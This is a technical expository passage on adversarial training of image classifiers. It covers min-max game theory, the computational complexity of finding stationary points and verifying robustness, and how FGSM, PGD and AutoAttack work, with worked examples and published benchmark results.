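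Hu and Simchi-Levi partly answer the open question of whether a method that uses only losses and gradients can converge only to local minimax points. After each gradient step, their algorithm tries a random nearby δ and adopts it if the loss rises by more than a certain margin, so it doesn't stay at a point where the attacker could do better nearby. The global guarantee assumes a smooth function, no limits on θ or δ, and no degenerate stationary points. But adversarial training limits δ, and as the cosine example showed, the best θ may not belong to any local minimax point.

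### Why the target is φ(θ)

Jin and colleagues give adversarial training as a standard example of a sequential game because the attacker moves after seeing the weights. After training, the defender keeps the weights θ but has no further use for the perturbations δ, because a real attacker will compute new ones. The weights should therefore be judged by the size of φ(θ), whether or not they form a saddle point with some δ.

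Luo and colleagues argue for minimising φ directly, because stationarity in the game does not directly address the worst response to a given choice of weights. Nobody can evaluate φ exactly for a large network, so training has to rely on an attack that comes close to the worst case.

The function f(θ, δ) = θδ shows how an exact attack helps the defender. Let δ lie between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. Before each of the defender's steps, the attacker finds the worst δ, which is 1 if θ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The defender then steps against the slope of f at that δ, which is also the slope of φ except at θ = 0. With η = 0.1, θ goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.8, and reaches the solution, 0, after ten steps. From a start that is not a multiple of 0.1, θ would end up alternating between two points within 0.1 of the solution, and it would stay that close even though δ never settled.

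### Linear classifiers that never settle

Finding the worst perturbations exactly is not enough if the defender overreacts to them. Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best responses, in which the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current weights and the defender then finds the best weights for the perturbed data. Their classifier is linear and predicts the sign of w·x. Its loss is the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) over the data, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The features (the entries of x) are independent given the label y, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move each class's mean to zero or past it.

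Alternating between the best attack and the best weight can fail to converge even with a single non-robust feature. Suppose the feature always equals 0.1y, ε = 0.25, λ = 0.1, and the initial weight is positive. The attacker shifts every input by −0.25y, to −0.15y, and the best weight for this data is −1.5. Because this weight is negative, the attacker now shifts the original inputs the other way, to 0.35y, and the best weight becomes about 2.86. The next attack shifts the inputs to −0.15y again, so the weight alternates between −1.5 and 2.86 forever. The classifiers with negative weight misclassify every unaltered input.

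Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next unless it is zero. They then consider data with one fairly reliable feature and many non-robust ones whose averages are below ε/2. If there are enough non-robust features and λ is large enough, the classifier keeps putting substantial weight on them, and the weights never converge. The example helps explain the ε/2 condition. The attack moved the feature from 0.1y to −0.15y, which is farther from zero, so the feature became a stronger predictor of the label but with the opposite sign.

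The game has a Nash equilibrium even though it is not convex-concave. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε, but each non-robust feature only by −yμᵢ, which makes its average zero. The non-robust feature is then useless, so the defender gives it zero weight. The attacker has no reason to change the perturbation, because altering a feature with zero weight does not affect the loss. All equilibria share the same classifier, which gives zero weight to the non-robust features. Since a saddle point is also a global minimax point, this classifier minimises φ, and the defender can find it by minimising the formula for the worst-case loss.

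Alternating best responses miss the equilibrium because of how they break a tie. When a weight is zero, every perturbation of that feature is equally good for the attacker, and the usual formula, −yε·sign(w), leaves the feature unchanged. The defender then sees an unaltered, informative feature and starts using it again.

The model exaggerates the problem by letting the defender refit the weights completely in every round, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes one small gradient step before recomputing the attack. With small steps, the weight in the one-feature example would stay near zero. Balcan and colleagues do report experiments in which standard adversarial training failed to converge, but their proof is mainly a warning against refitting a model fully to each new batch of adversarial examples.

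### Choosing a classifier at random

In the game with two classifiers, the defender's best fixed choice has a loss of 3. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose a classifier for each input, the expected loss is 2 against either perturbation, provided the attacker cannot see the result. If the attacker also picks A or B by a coin toss, neither side can gain by changing its odds, and the pair of random strategies is called a mixed equilibrium. Jin and colleagues cite a 1952 theorem by Irving Glicksberg, which shows that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. The order of play then does not affect the expected loss.

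The main theoretical argument for randomised classifiers is that no equilibrium exists if both the classifier and the attacker are deterministic. According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved this in 2020. The proof assumes an attacker who perturbs an input only if that would change the prediction. Balcan's attacker perturbs inputs regardless, so the two results do not conflict. Meunier and colleagues studied mixed equilibria of the adversarial game in 2021.

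The benefit depends on keeping the draw secret and limiting the number of attempts. If perturbation A fools only classifier 2, each attempt against the coin-tossing defender succeeds half the time, and an attacker who can try ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of failing every time. If the defender tosses the coin once and then releases the chosen network, the attacker again faces a fixed classifier.

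Randomising also makes the optimisation larger. Jin and colleagues show that an even mixture of finitely many classifiers can come within τ of the best expected loss, but the number their theorem requires grows with the dimension of the attack and with 1/τ². For one shared perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, with τ at a tenth of the largest change in loss the theorem allows, the formula gives about 700,000 classifiers, times an unspecified constant. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the defender would still have to choose all their weights together by solving another min-max problem of the same kind.

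## How hard a solution is to find in the worst case

A stationary point is the weakest kind of solution described so far, and at least one always exists for a smooth loss on closed, bounded and convex sets. Gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in a reasonable number of steps when there is no attacker, but no algorithm can do this efficiently for every smooth loss when there is one. For the form of problem that adversarial training takes, the proofs of this date only from 2026.

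### Four classes of problem

One way to measure difficulty is to count queries. In each query, an algorithm picks a point and learns the loss and its gradient there, and all other computation is free. The algorithm must reach accuracy τ, which for a stationary point means that no allowed move improves either player's position by more than τ to first order. Let d be the number of variables that each player controls. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, give these counts for smooth losses when each player chooses from a fixed set:

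| Loss | What the algorithm finds | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in θ, concave in δ | Approximate global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| Non-convex in θ, no attacker | Approximate stationary point | At most proportional to 1/τ² |
| Non-convex in θ, concave in δ | Approximate stationary point | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| Non-convex in θ, non-concave in δ | Approximate stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/τ |

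In the convex-concave case, the computation needed grows with the number of correct digits rather than with 1/τ. Other methods achieve this, but plain gradient descent-ascent does not, because it drifts away from the solution when the objective is θδ.

The step count for minimisation follows from the descent lemma. With step size 1/K, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2K), which is more than τ²/(2K) while the gradient is longer than τ. If the loss starts at B and cannot fall below zero, there can be at most 2KB/τ² such steps. For K = B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of weights. But getting close to the lowest possible loss is intractable in the worst case, even without an attacker.

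If the loss is concave in δ, gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation. An algorithm can then approximate φ(θ) closely and run gradient descent on it, which still takes only polynomially many queries. Adversarial training of a neural network belongs to the last class in the table, where gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum that is not the worst perturbation.

### Following a line with and without a potential

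Complexity theorists classify the search for stationary points using PPAD, a class they define through a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. NP-completeness, the best-known mark of a hard problem, doesn't fit because it concerns whether a solution exists, and a stationary point always exists here.

The puzzle has a set of nodes, each labelled with a string of N bits. Every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. One short program computes the node after any given node, and another computes the node before it. The all-zeros node starts a line, and the task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the line from the all-zeros node has to end somewhere. With three bits, the line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and stop, so 110 is an answer. With 100 bits, the line may pass through nearly 2¹⁰⁰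 nodes. Following it at a billion nodes a second could take 40 trillion years, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

PPAD contains the search problems that an algorithm can efficiently translate into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, including finding Nash equilibria of two-player games. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding an approximate stationary point is in PPAD. One step of gradient descent-ascent, followed by projection back into the allowed sets, is a continuous map from those sets to themselves. By Brouwer's theorem, such a map leaves some point unmoved, and that point is stationary.

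Minimisation is easier because it has an extra feature called a potential. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the puzzle, End-of-Potential-Line, in which a third program gives each node a potential, a number that rises along every arrow. The class CLS (continuous local search) contains the problems that translate into this variant. Finding a stationary point of an ordinary loss is one of the hardest problems in CLS, with the negative of the loss as its potential.

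A line with a potential can still be exponentially long, because the potential may take exponentially many values. The potential helps bound the line's length when every step changes it by a substantial amount. Gradient descent lowers the loss by at least τ²/(2K) per step, so at moderate accuracy the line is short enough to follow. At τ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the same bound allows about 2²⁰⁰ steps. The hardness results for minimisation concern accuracies of this kind.

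In a min-max problem, the loss cannot serve as a potential because the defender's moves lower it and the attacker's moves raise it. The two can therefore pass through an enormous number of positions while the loss stays between 0 and B. The circling on θδ is a small example. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, call gradient descent-ascent a pure fixed-point problem for this reason. The robust loss φ(θ) would be a potential if an algorithm could compute it, which is possible when the loss is concave in δ.

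### Hardness that depended on linked choices

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis also gave the first hardness results. They proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete, and that any algorithm for it needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, 1/τ, and the steepness and curvature of the loss. It is NP-hard to decide whether a saddle point exists, even an approximate one.

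Their result for stationary points needed a constraint that links the players' choices, such as a rule that θ and δ may differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate. A simpler proof by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, makes the role of the link clear. Take any function F that assigns a direction to every point, and let

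f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)·F(θ)

The gradient with respect to δ is −F(θ), so the attacker, who increases the loss, moves along −F(θ). The gradient with respect to θ is F(θ) plus an extra term proportional to θ − δ. As long as the constraint keeps θ close to δ, this term is small, and the defender, who decreases the loss, also moves almost along −F(θ). The two players therefore move together. F can be any vector field, including one that goes round in circles or encodes a hard fixed-point problem. The gradient of a single loss could not produce such a field, because following the negative gradient always decreases the loss.

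The 2024 proof uses a loss that is quadratic in θ and linear in δ. Without the constraint linking θ and δ, this loss would belong to the third class in the table and be tractable, so the constraint makes the problem hard. The proof also shows that the problem remains hard when the players consider much shorter moves. If they may consider only moves below a certain length, every point counts as a solution. Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for moves about d³⁰ times that length, and Bernasconi and colleagues reduced the factor to √d. For d = 100, the factor falls from 10⁶⁰ to 10.

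Adversarial training has no such link between the two players' choices. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε regardless of the weights, and the attack does not restrict which weights the defender may choose. So for more than five years, the main hardness theorem for min-max problems did not cover adversarial training.

### February 2026: players who choose independently

Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other. The problem remains hard if 1/τ and the range, steepness and curvature of the loss grow only polynomially with d. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in all of these quantities would solve End-of-the-Line in polynomial time, so PPAD would equal P.

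The proof builds a loss whose stationary points encode solutions to a circuit puzzle called Pure-Circuit. The circuit's logic gates may form loops, so one can't always evaluate them in order. The task is to assign each node 0, 1 or "undefined" so that every gate's rule holds. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either is 1. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both its outputs, and if the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Finding such an assignment is PPAD-complete.

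Each node q gets two numbers between 0 and 1: θ_q, which the defender chooses, and δ_q, which the attacker chooses. The node counts as 1 if the numbers are far apart and as 0 if they are close together. Let s_q be the value that the node's gate computes from its inputs. A first attempt at the loss is the sum of s_q(θ_q + δ_q) over all nodes. When s_q = 1, the attacker raises δ_q to 1 and the defender lowers θ_q to 0, so the node correctly counts as 1.

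However, the node also feeds other gates, so moving θ_q or δ_q changes what those gates compute and thereby changes the loss. Because of this side effect, the two slopes become

slope in δ_q: s_q + 2(δ_q − θ_q)N_q

slope in θ_q: s_q − 2(δ_q − θ_q)N_q

where N_q, the noise, collects the effects on later gates. Suppose s_q = 1 and N_q = −5. Then the pair θ_q = 0, δ_q = 0.1 is stationary. The attacker's slope is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, and the defender would like to lower θ_q but has reached the edge. The gap is only 0.1, so the node counts as 0 when it should be 1.

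Nobody knows N_q in advance, so the construction makes many copies of each pair and tries a different correction M_i in each. The corrections are evenly spaced from a large negative number to a large positive one. Copy i adds the term M_i(δ_i − θ_i)² to the loss, which changes the noise in that copy to N_q + M_i. In the example, a copy with M_i = 5 has no noise, so its gap opens fully.

More copies also create more noise, because each gate's contribution to the loss sums over more pairs. The proof therefore has to show that the range of guesses grows faster than the noise. In a copy with a bad guess, one player gains by widening the gap and the other by closing it. One moves away and the other follows until both are near the same edge, and at a stationary point the gap is at most about 1/|N_q + M_i|. Adding up these bounds gives a sum like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only as the logarithm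 of the number of copies, while the range of guesses grows in proportion to that number. With enough copies, some guess therefore comes close.

This argument works only if each gate's contribution vanishes when the gaps close, and θ_q + δ_q does not vanish. By Brouwer's theorem, any replacement that does vanish has a point where the gap is zero and neither player has an incentive to move, so a node can count as 0 although its gate computes 1. Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not remove these false solutions, so they made them hard to find by using the function from the 2024 proof, with F(z) = Dz + c for a matrix D and a vector c. A false solution then gives a point z that the current cannot move, because in each coordinate the current is nearly zero or pushes against an edge. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

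Every stationary point of the finished loss therefore gives either a correct assignment for the circuit or a solution to the hidden problem, found at a node that failed. The circuit and the hidden problem encode the same End-of-the-Line puzzle, so either answer solves it.

### Queries, quadratic losses and single variables

The February proof allowed for an algorithm that makes few queries but does an enormous amount of computation between them. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues ruled this out. They added a type of gate whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying it, and built on a 1989 lower bound for finding Brouwer fixed points. Their theorem holds whether or not PPAD equals P, and it covers every method that learns about the loss only through its values and gradients.

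The bound is exponential only in a weak sense. It grows like 2 to the power dᶜ, where d is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive constant that may be small. If c were 0.1, the bound for a million variables would be only about 16 queries. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with problem size, but gives no estimate for a network of a particular size.

The losses in these proofs contain whole circuits, but the problem is also hard for much simpler losses. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for sums of simple products such as θ₁θ₂ + θ₁δ₁ − δ₁δ₂, in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three products. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), written at the same time, also proves PPAD-completeness for quadratic losses. Products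 like θ₁δ₁ are convex-concave, so they don't make the problem hard by themselves. The difficulty comes from products of one player's own variables, such as θ₁θ₂, which is not convex because it curves downwards in the direction where θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls.

To build gates from such simple pieces, the proof gives the terms very different weights. Heavily weighted terms fix the values of their variables, and the lighter terms are too weak to change those values. The resulting polynomial has products of three variables, which the proof replaces with products of two by adding variables. Without an attacker, minimising a quadratic loss is easy at the accuracies used here, and the known hardness results for it require 1/τ to be around 2ᵈ.

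In October 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues studied the smallest case, in which each player chooses one number between 0 and 1. The goal is to find a pair of numbers that one projected gradient step moves by at most τ. At moderate accuracy this is easy, because an algorithm can check a grid of roughly 1/τ² points. The open question was whether the computation needed could grow with log(1/τ) instead, as in the convex-concave case. They proved that the problem is CLS-hard, which makes such an algorithm unlikely. They also proved that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√τ queries. For τ = 10⁻⁶ that is about 1,000 queries, up to a constant factor, whereas log₂(1/τ) is about 20.

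The proof represents the lines of End-of-Potential-Line as paths on a grid that go only right and up. It then constructs a loss whose stationary points occur only where a path starts or ends, excluding the given starting node. This shows that the problem is CLS-hard, but whether it is PPAD-hard for a fixed number of variables remains open.

### Exact robustness of a neural network

None of these theorems is specifically about neural networks. The hardness results that are concern exact robustness rather than stationary points.

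Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of a network, they asked whether any input meets them all. The search for an adversarial example has this form, because the input must lie within ε of an image and the output must favour a wrong label. They claimed that the problem is NP-complete, and argued for its hardness by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then

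1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. With n clauses, these outputs add up to n only if every clause is true.

The claim is correct, but the published proof has a gap: it does not exclude all network inputs between 0 and 1. To exclude them, the proof requires max(0, r − x) + max(0, x − 1 + r) to lie between 0 and r, for a small number r. But this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement allows that value. For example, no truth value satisfies both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", yet the network accepts x = 0.5 because each clause then adds up to 1.5. Requiring max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 would close the gap by forcing x to be exactly 0 or 1.

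*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) also criticises the argument that the problem is in NP, because it lets an algorithm guess real numbers without limiting their length. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness. They showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth.

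Finding a successful attack is NP-complete, and anyone can check an attack by running the network on it. Proving that no attack exists is coNP-complete, and such proofs have no short form that works in general. People often shorten the result to "verifying a network is NP-complete", which blurs this distinction. Katz and colleagues built a solver for such proofs and tested it on a network with 300 ReLU units from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds with a perturbation limit of 0.01, 1,331 seconds with 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) with 0.1.

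An attacker looks for a perturbation that changes the label, while robust training looks for weights that keep the label the same under every perturbation. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. Even if every question about attacks could be answered instantly, the defender would still have to search for the weights. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete and that finding robust weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input.

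If the weights were unrestricted, a single input would be easy to protect, because setting every weight to zero gives all inputs the same label, which no attack can change. The theorem rules this out by limiting which weights are valid. In the proof, the adjustable weights can only be 0 or 1 and act as variables in a logical formula that the rest of the network computes. (The printed definition joins validity and robustness with "implies", which any invalid weights would satisfy, but the proof correctly uses "and".) The result therefore does not directly cover ordinary adversarial training, where the weights vary freely and the difficulty is to label many images correctly at once.

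Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their hard networks may not resemble those found in practice. They still suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, since logic puzzles of the defender's form are much harder in practice than those of the attacker's form. The analogy is reasonable but proves little about trained networks. They also give a plainer reason, that an attacker can work on one input at a time while a defender must protect a large share of all inputs.

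The Σ₂ᵖ result applies to robustness acquired in training, and Marro and Lombardi propose a way to avoid it. Their classifier attacks each input as it arrives and flags the input if the attack succeeds. Suppose x′ is an adversarial version of x within distance ε. Then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label, so an exact attack on x′ succeeds and the classifier flags x′. This method requires an NP-hard computation for every input, and it also flags unaltered images near a decision boundary.

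### What the theorems mean for training

The 2026 theorems cover problems where the minimizing and maximizing variables come from separate sets, as the weights and perturbations do in adversarial training. They show that no gradient method is guaranteed to find a stationary point quickly for every smooth loss of this form. A paper that proves fast convergence for a min-max method must therefore assume something more about the loss, and readers should check whether a neural network satisfies that assumption.

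The theorems do not show that solutions are hard to find for the losses of real networks. The February construction uses more than 2⁶⁴ copies of each pair of variables and requires an accuracy finer than 10⁻⁴², whereas the 32-bit arithmetic common in training keeps about seven significant digits. Those constants are probably far from the best possible. But the later high-dimensional results still require finer accuracy as d grows, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni list the case of fixed accuracy as an open problem.

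The theorems also concern finding stationary points, while the defender wants a small robust loss φ(θ). Stricter local solutions, such as local saddle points, are at least as hard to find, since they must also be stationary. But the V-shaped example in the previous section showed that weights can have a small robust loss without being part of any stationary point, so the PPAD results do not rule out finding such weights. Ordinary training is a precedent, since networks usually train well even though the problem is intractable in the worst case.

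There is some direct evidence that the attacker's half of the problem is easier on trained networks than in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi compared seven quick attacks with an exact solver on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average, the best of these attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2% to 5%. However, the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the full experiment still took about 45,000 core-hours. The comparison also left out the cases where the solver failed to find an exact optimum (12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), which may include the hardest ones.

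## Approximating the worst-case perturbation

Each weight update in adversarial training needs a harmful perturbation for every image in the batch. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, so practitioners use an attack that searches locally, following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss it reaches may be lower than the true maximum. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this difference the network's "obscurity" to the attack. The difference can be close to zero or close to all of the claimed robustness, and the attack's result alone doesn't show which.

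### FGSM and PGD line by line

For an ℓ∞ limit of ε and fixed weights, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) runs as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to the input x.
2. Set each entry of δ to ε where the matching entry of g is positive, and to −ε where it is negative.
3. Clip x + δ to the valid range.

FGSM takes a single gradient computation, but it relies on the slope at x holding out to the edge of the perturbation set. Suppose the input is one number, ε = 1, and the loss is δ − δ². The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0 again, and misses the peak of 0.25 at δ = 0.5.

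Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid range.
2. Compute g at the current point x + δ.
3. Add α to each entry of δ where g is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Project δ back into the perturbation set by replacing entries above ε with ε and entries below −ε with −ε. Then clip x + δ to the valid range.
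5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the search has taken K steps.
6. Keep δ if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Return to line 1 for each further restart, and finally output the δ that was kept.

For the loss δ − δ², with α = 0.2 and a start at 0, PGD moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, where the loss is 0.24. A smaller α would get closer to the peak but take more steps. For an ℓ2 limit, line 3 moves a fixed distance along the gradient itself, and line 4 shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

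The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together, because their product limits how far each entry of the perturbation can move. An entry that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which cover a distance of 0.4, while such an entry needs 0.6. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they trained with 7 steps of 2/255, which cover 14/255 of the required 16/255. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training steps from 10 to 40 with a step size of α = ε/6, and the extra steps made the network little or no more robust. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole set. The step size mattered more, and with 20 steps they got the most robust networks from α = ε/2 or ε/4.

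No single attack setting suits every network. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report that taking sign steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy, a popular choice, was suboptimal for every dataset and model they had tested over a year. They usually start with Adam instead, an optimiser that scales each entry's step using past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the attack and again at three quarters. When computation is limited, they advise tuning the attack with one restart and then using the remaining computation for more restarts.

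Training usually does not use restarts. Mądry and colleagues point out that each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up, so restarting several times within a batch brings no benefit.

### A loss with two peaks

In the small network with one hidden layer, the starting point decided which of two peaks a gradient search reached. The following loss shows how often random starts find the higher one:

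g(δ) = δ² + 0.2δ, with δ between −1 and 1

The slope of g is 2δ + 0.2, which is negative to the left of −0.1 and positive to the right. The two local maxima are at the ends, g(1) = 1.2 and g(−1) = 0.8. With α = 0.25, a search that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.55, 0.8 and then 1.05, which the projection moves back to 1. A search that starts at −0.3 moves to −0.55, −0.8 and then −1, and stays there however many steps it takes, because the slope still points outwards.

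Starting points between −1 and −0.1, which make up 45% of the range, lead to the lower peak. One run of PGD therefore misses the higher peak 45% of the time. The probability that five independent runs all miss it is 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%, and for ten runs it is about 0.03%.

Restarts work well here because the higher peak attracts more than half of the starts. If it attracted only one start in a thousand, a hundred restarts would find it less than 10% of the time. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how much of an input's neighbourhood is adversarial, also distinguishes wide regions from high ones. The region that covers the most space may be fairly flat, with the highest peak elsewhere.

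### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the local maxima of the loss differ. For a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 10⁵ random starts per image until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

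The runs ended at many separate maxima with nearly the same loss. The distances between the maxima were close to those between random points in the perturbation set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

From this they conjectured that attacks that use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing power rather than all conceivable opponents.

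Theory supports a small part of this. A paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020 proves that, for a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, projected gradient ascent finds a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. The proof doesn't bound how far that maximum lies below the global one.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. A toy example shows that close agreement between restarts cannot rule this out. Let the input have 3,072 entries, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and let the loss be the average of g(δᵢ) over the entries, with g as above. PGD treats each entry separately, so about 55% of the entries end at 1 and the rest at −1. The final loss is then 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 1.02, and it varies between runs by only about 0.004. The best of 10⁵ restarts would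 reach about 1.035. The maxima found would also be far apart and almost at right angles, as in the experiment. Yet the true maximum is 1.2, which FGSM finds here in one step from δ = 0 because every slope there is positive. Real losses don't separate by entry like this, but the example is a reason to try different kinds of attack as well as more restarts of the same one.

### Training on FGSM or on PGD

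The quality of the attack used in training can decide whether the network becomes robust at all. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255. The table gives the share of test images it classified correctly:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
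| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Anyone who tested the second network with FGSM alone would have called it almost perfectly robust, but PGD fooled it on every image. It even did better on FGSM examples than on clean images. An attacker uses the correct label to compute δ, so a network can learn to read the label off the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking. Mądry and colleagues blame the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can overfit. At smaller ε, they note, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. (One-step training can also start well and then collapse, which belongs with the attempts to make training cheaper.)

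The third network shows no such gap between attacks, although its accuracy still drops by 4.2 points when PGD takes 20 steps instead of the 7 used in training. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with the attack used in training. They add that a second attack helps little if it is nearly the same as the first, as with PGD and the older iterated version of FGSM, which differ only in the random start.

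### AutoAttack

PGD was still the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), but it needs tuning, and the people who tune it often want it to fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore designed a version that sets its own step size. They had found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off below the loss that other methods reach, even over 1,000 steps, so running many steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

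Auto-PGD searches widely at first, then takes smaller steps to refine what it has found. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and decides at checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at that checkpoint. After halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the early, long steps from changing direction too abruptly.

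AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a different objective, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label by treating the boundary between two labels as locally flat.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, for 5,000 queries.

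An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defence, originally reported to have a robust accuracy of 52.4%, shows why it helps to use different attacks. FAB didn't fool the network on any image, while the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

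Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

Later attacks lowered the accuracy of the networks trained by Mądry and colleagues much less. On MNIST, the group's strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, had left accuracy at 89.3%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 88.50%, and Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 88.21% with carefully tuned PGD. On CIFAR-10, the original figure was 45.8%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 44.04% for the network the group had released as a public challenge, and Gowal and colleagues got 44.03% by targeting each wrong label in turn.

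These small drops are good evidence for the conjecture, but the strongest single attack within AutoAttack on the MNIST network was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It left accuracy at 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.57%, so it found adversarial examples that 100 steps of gradient search missed. Gowal and colleagues' result suggests, however, that the gradients were usable and that the search needed better settings.

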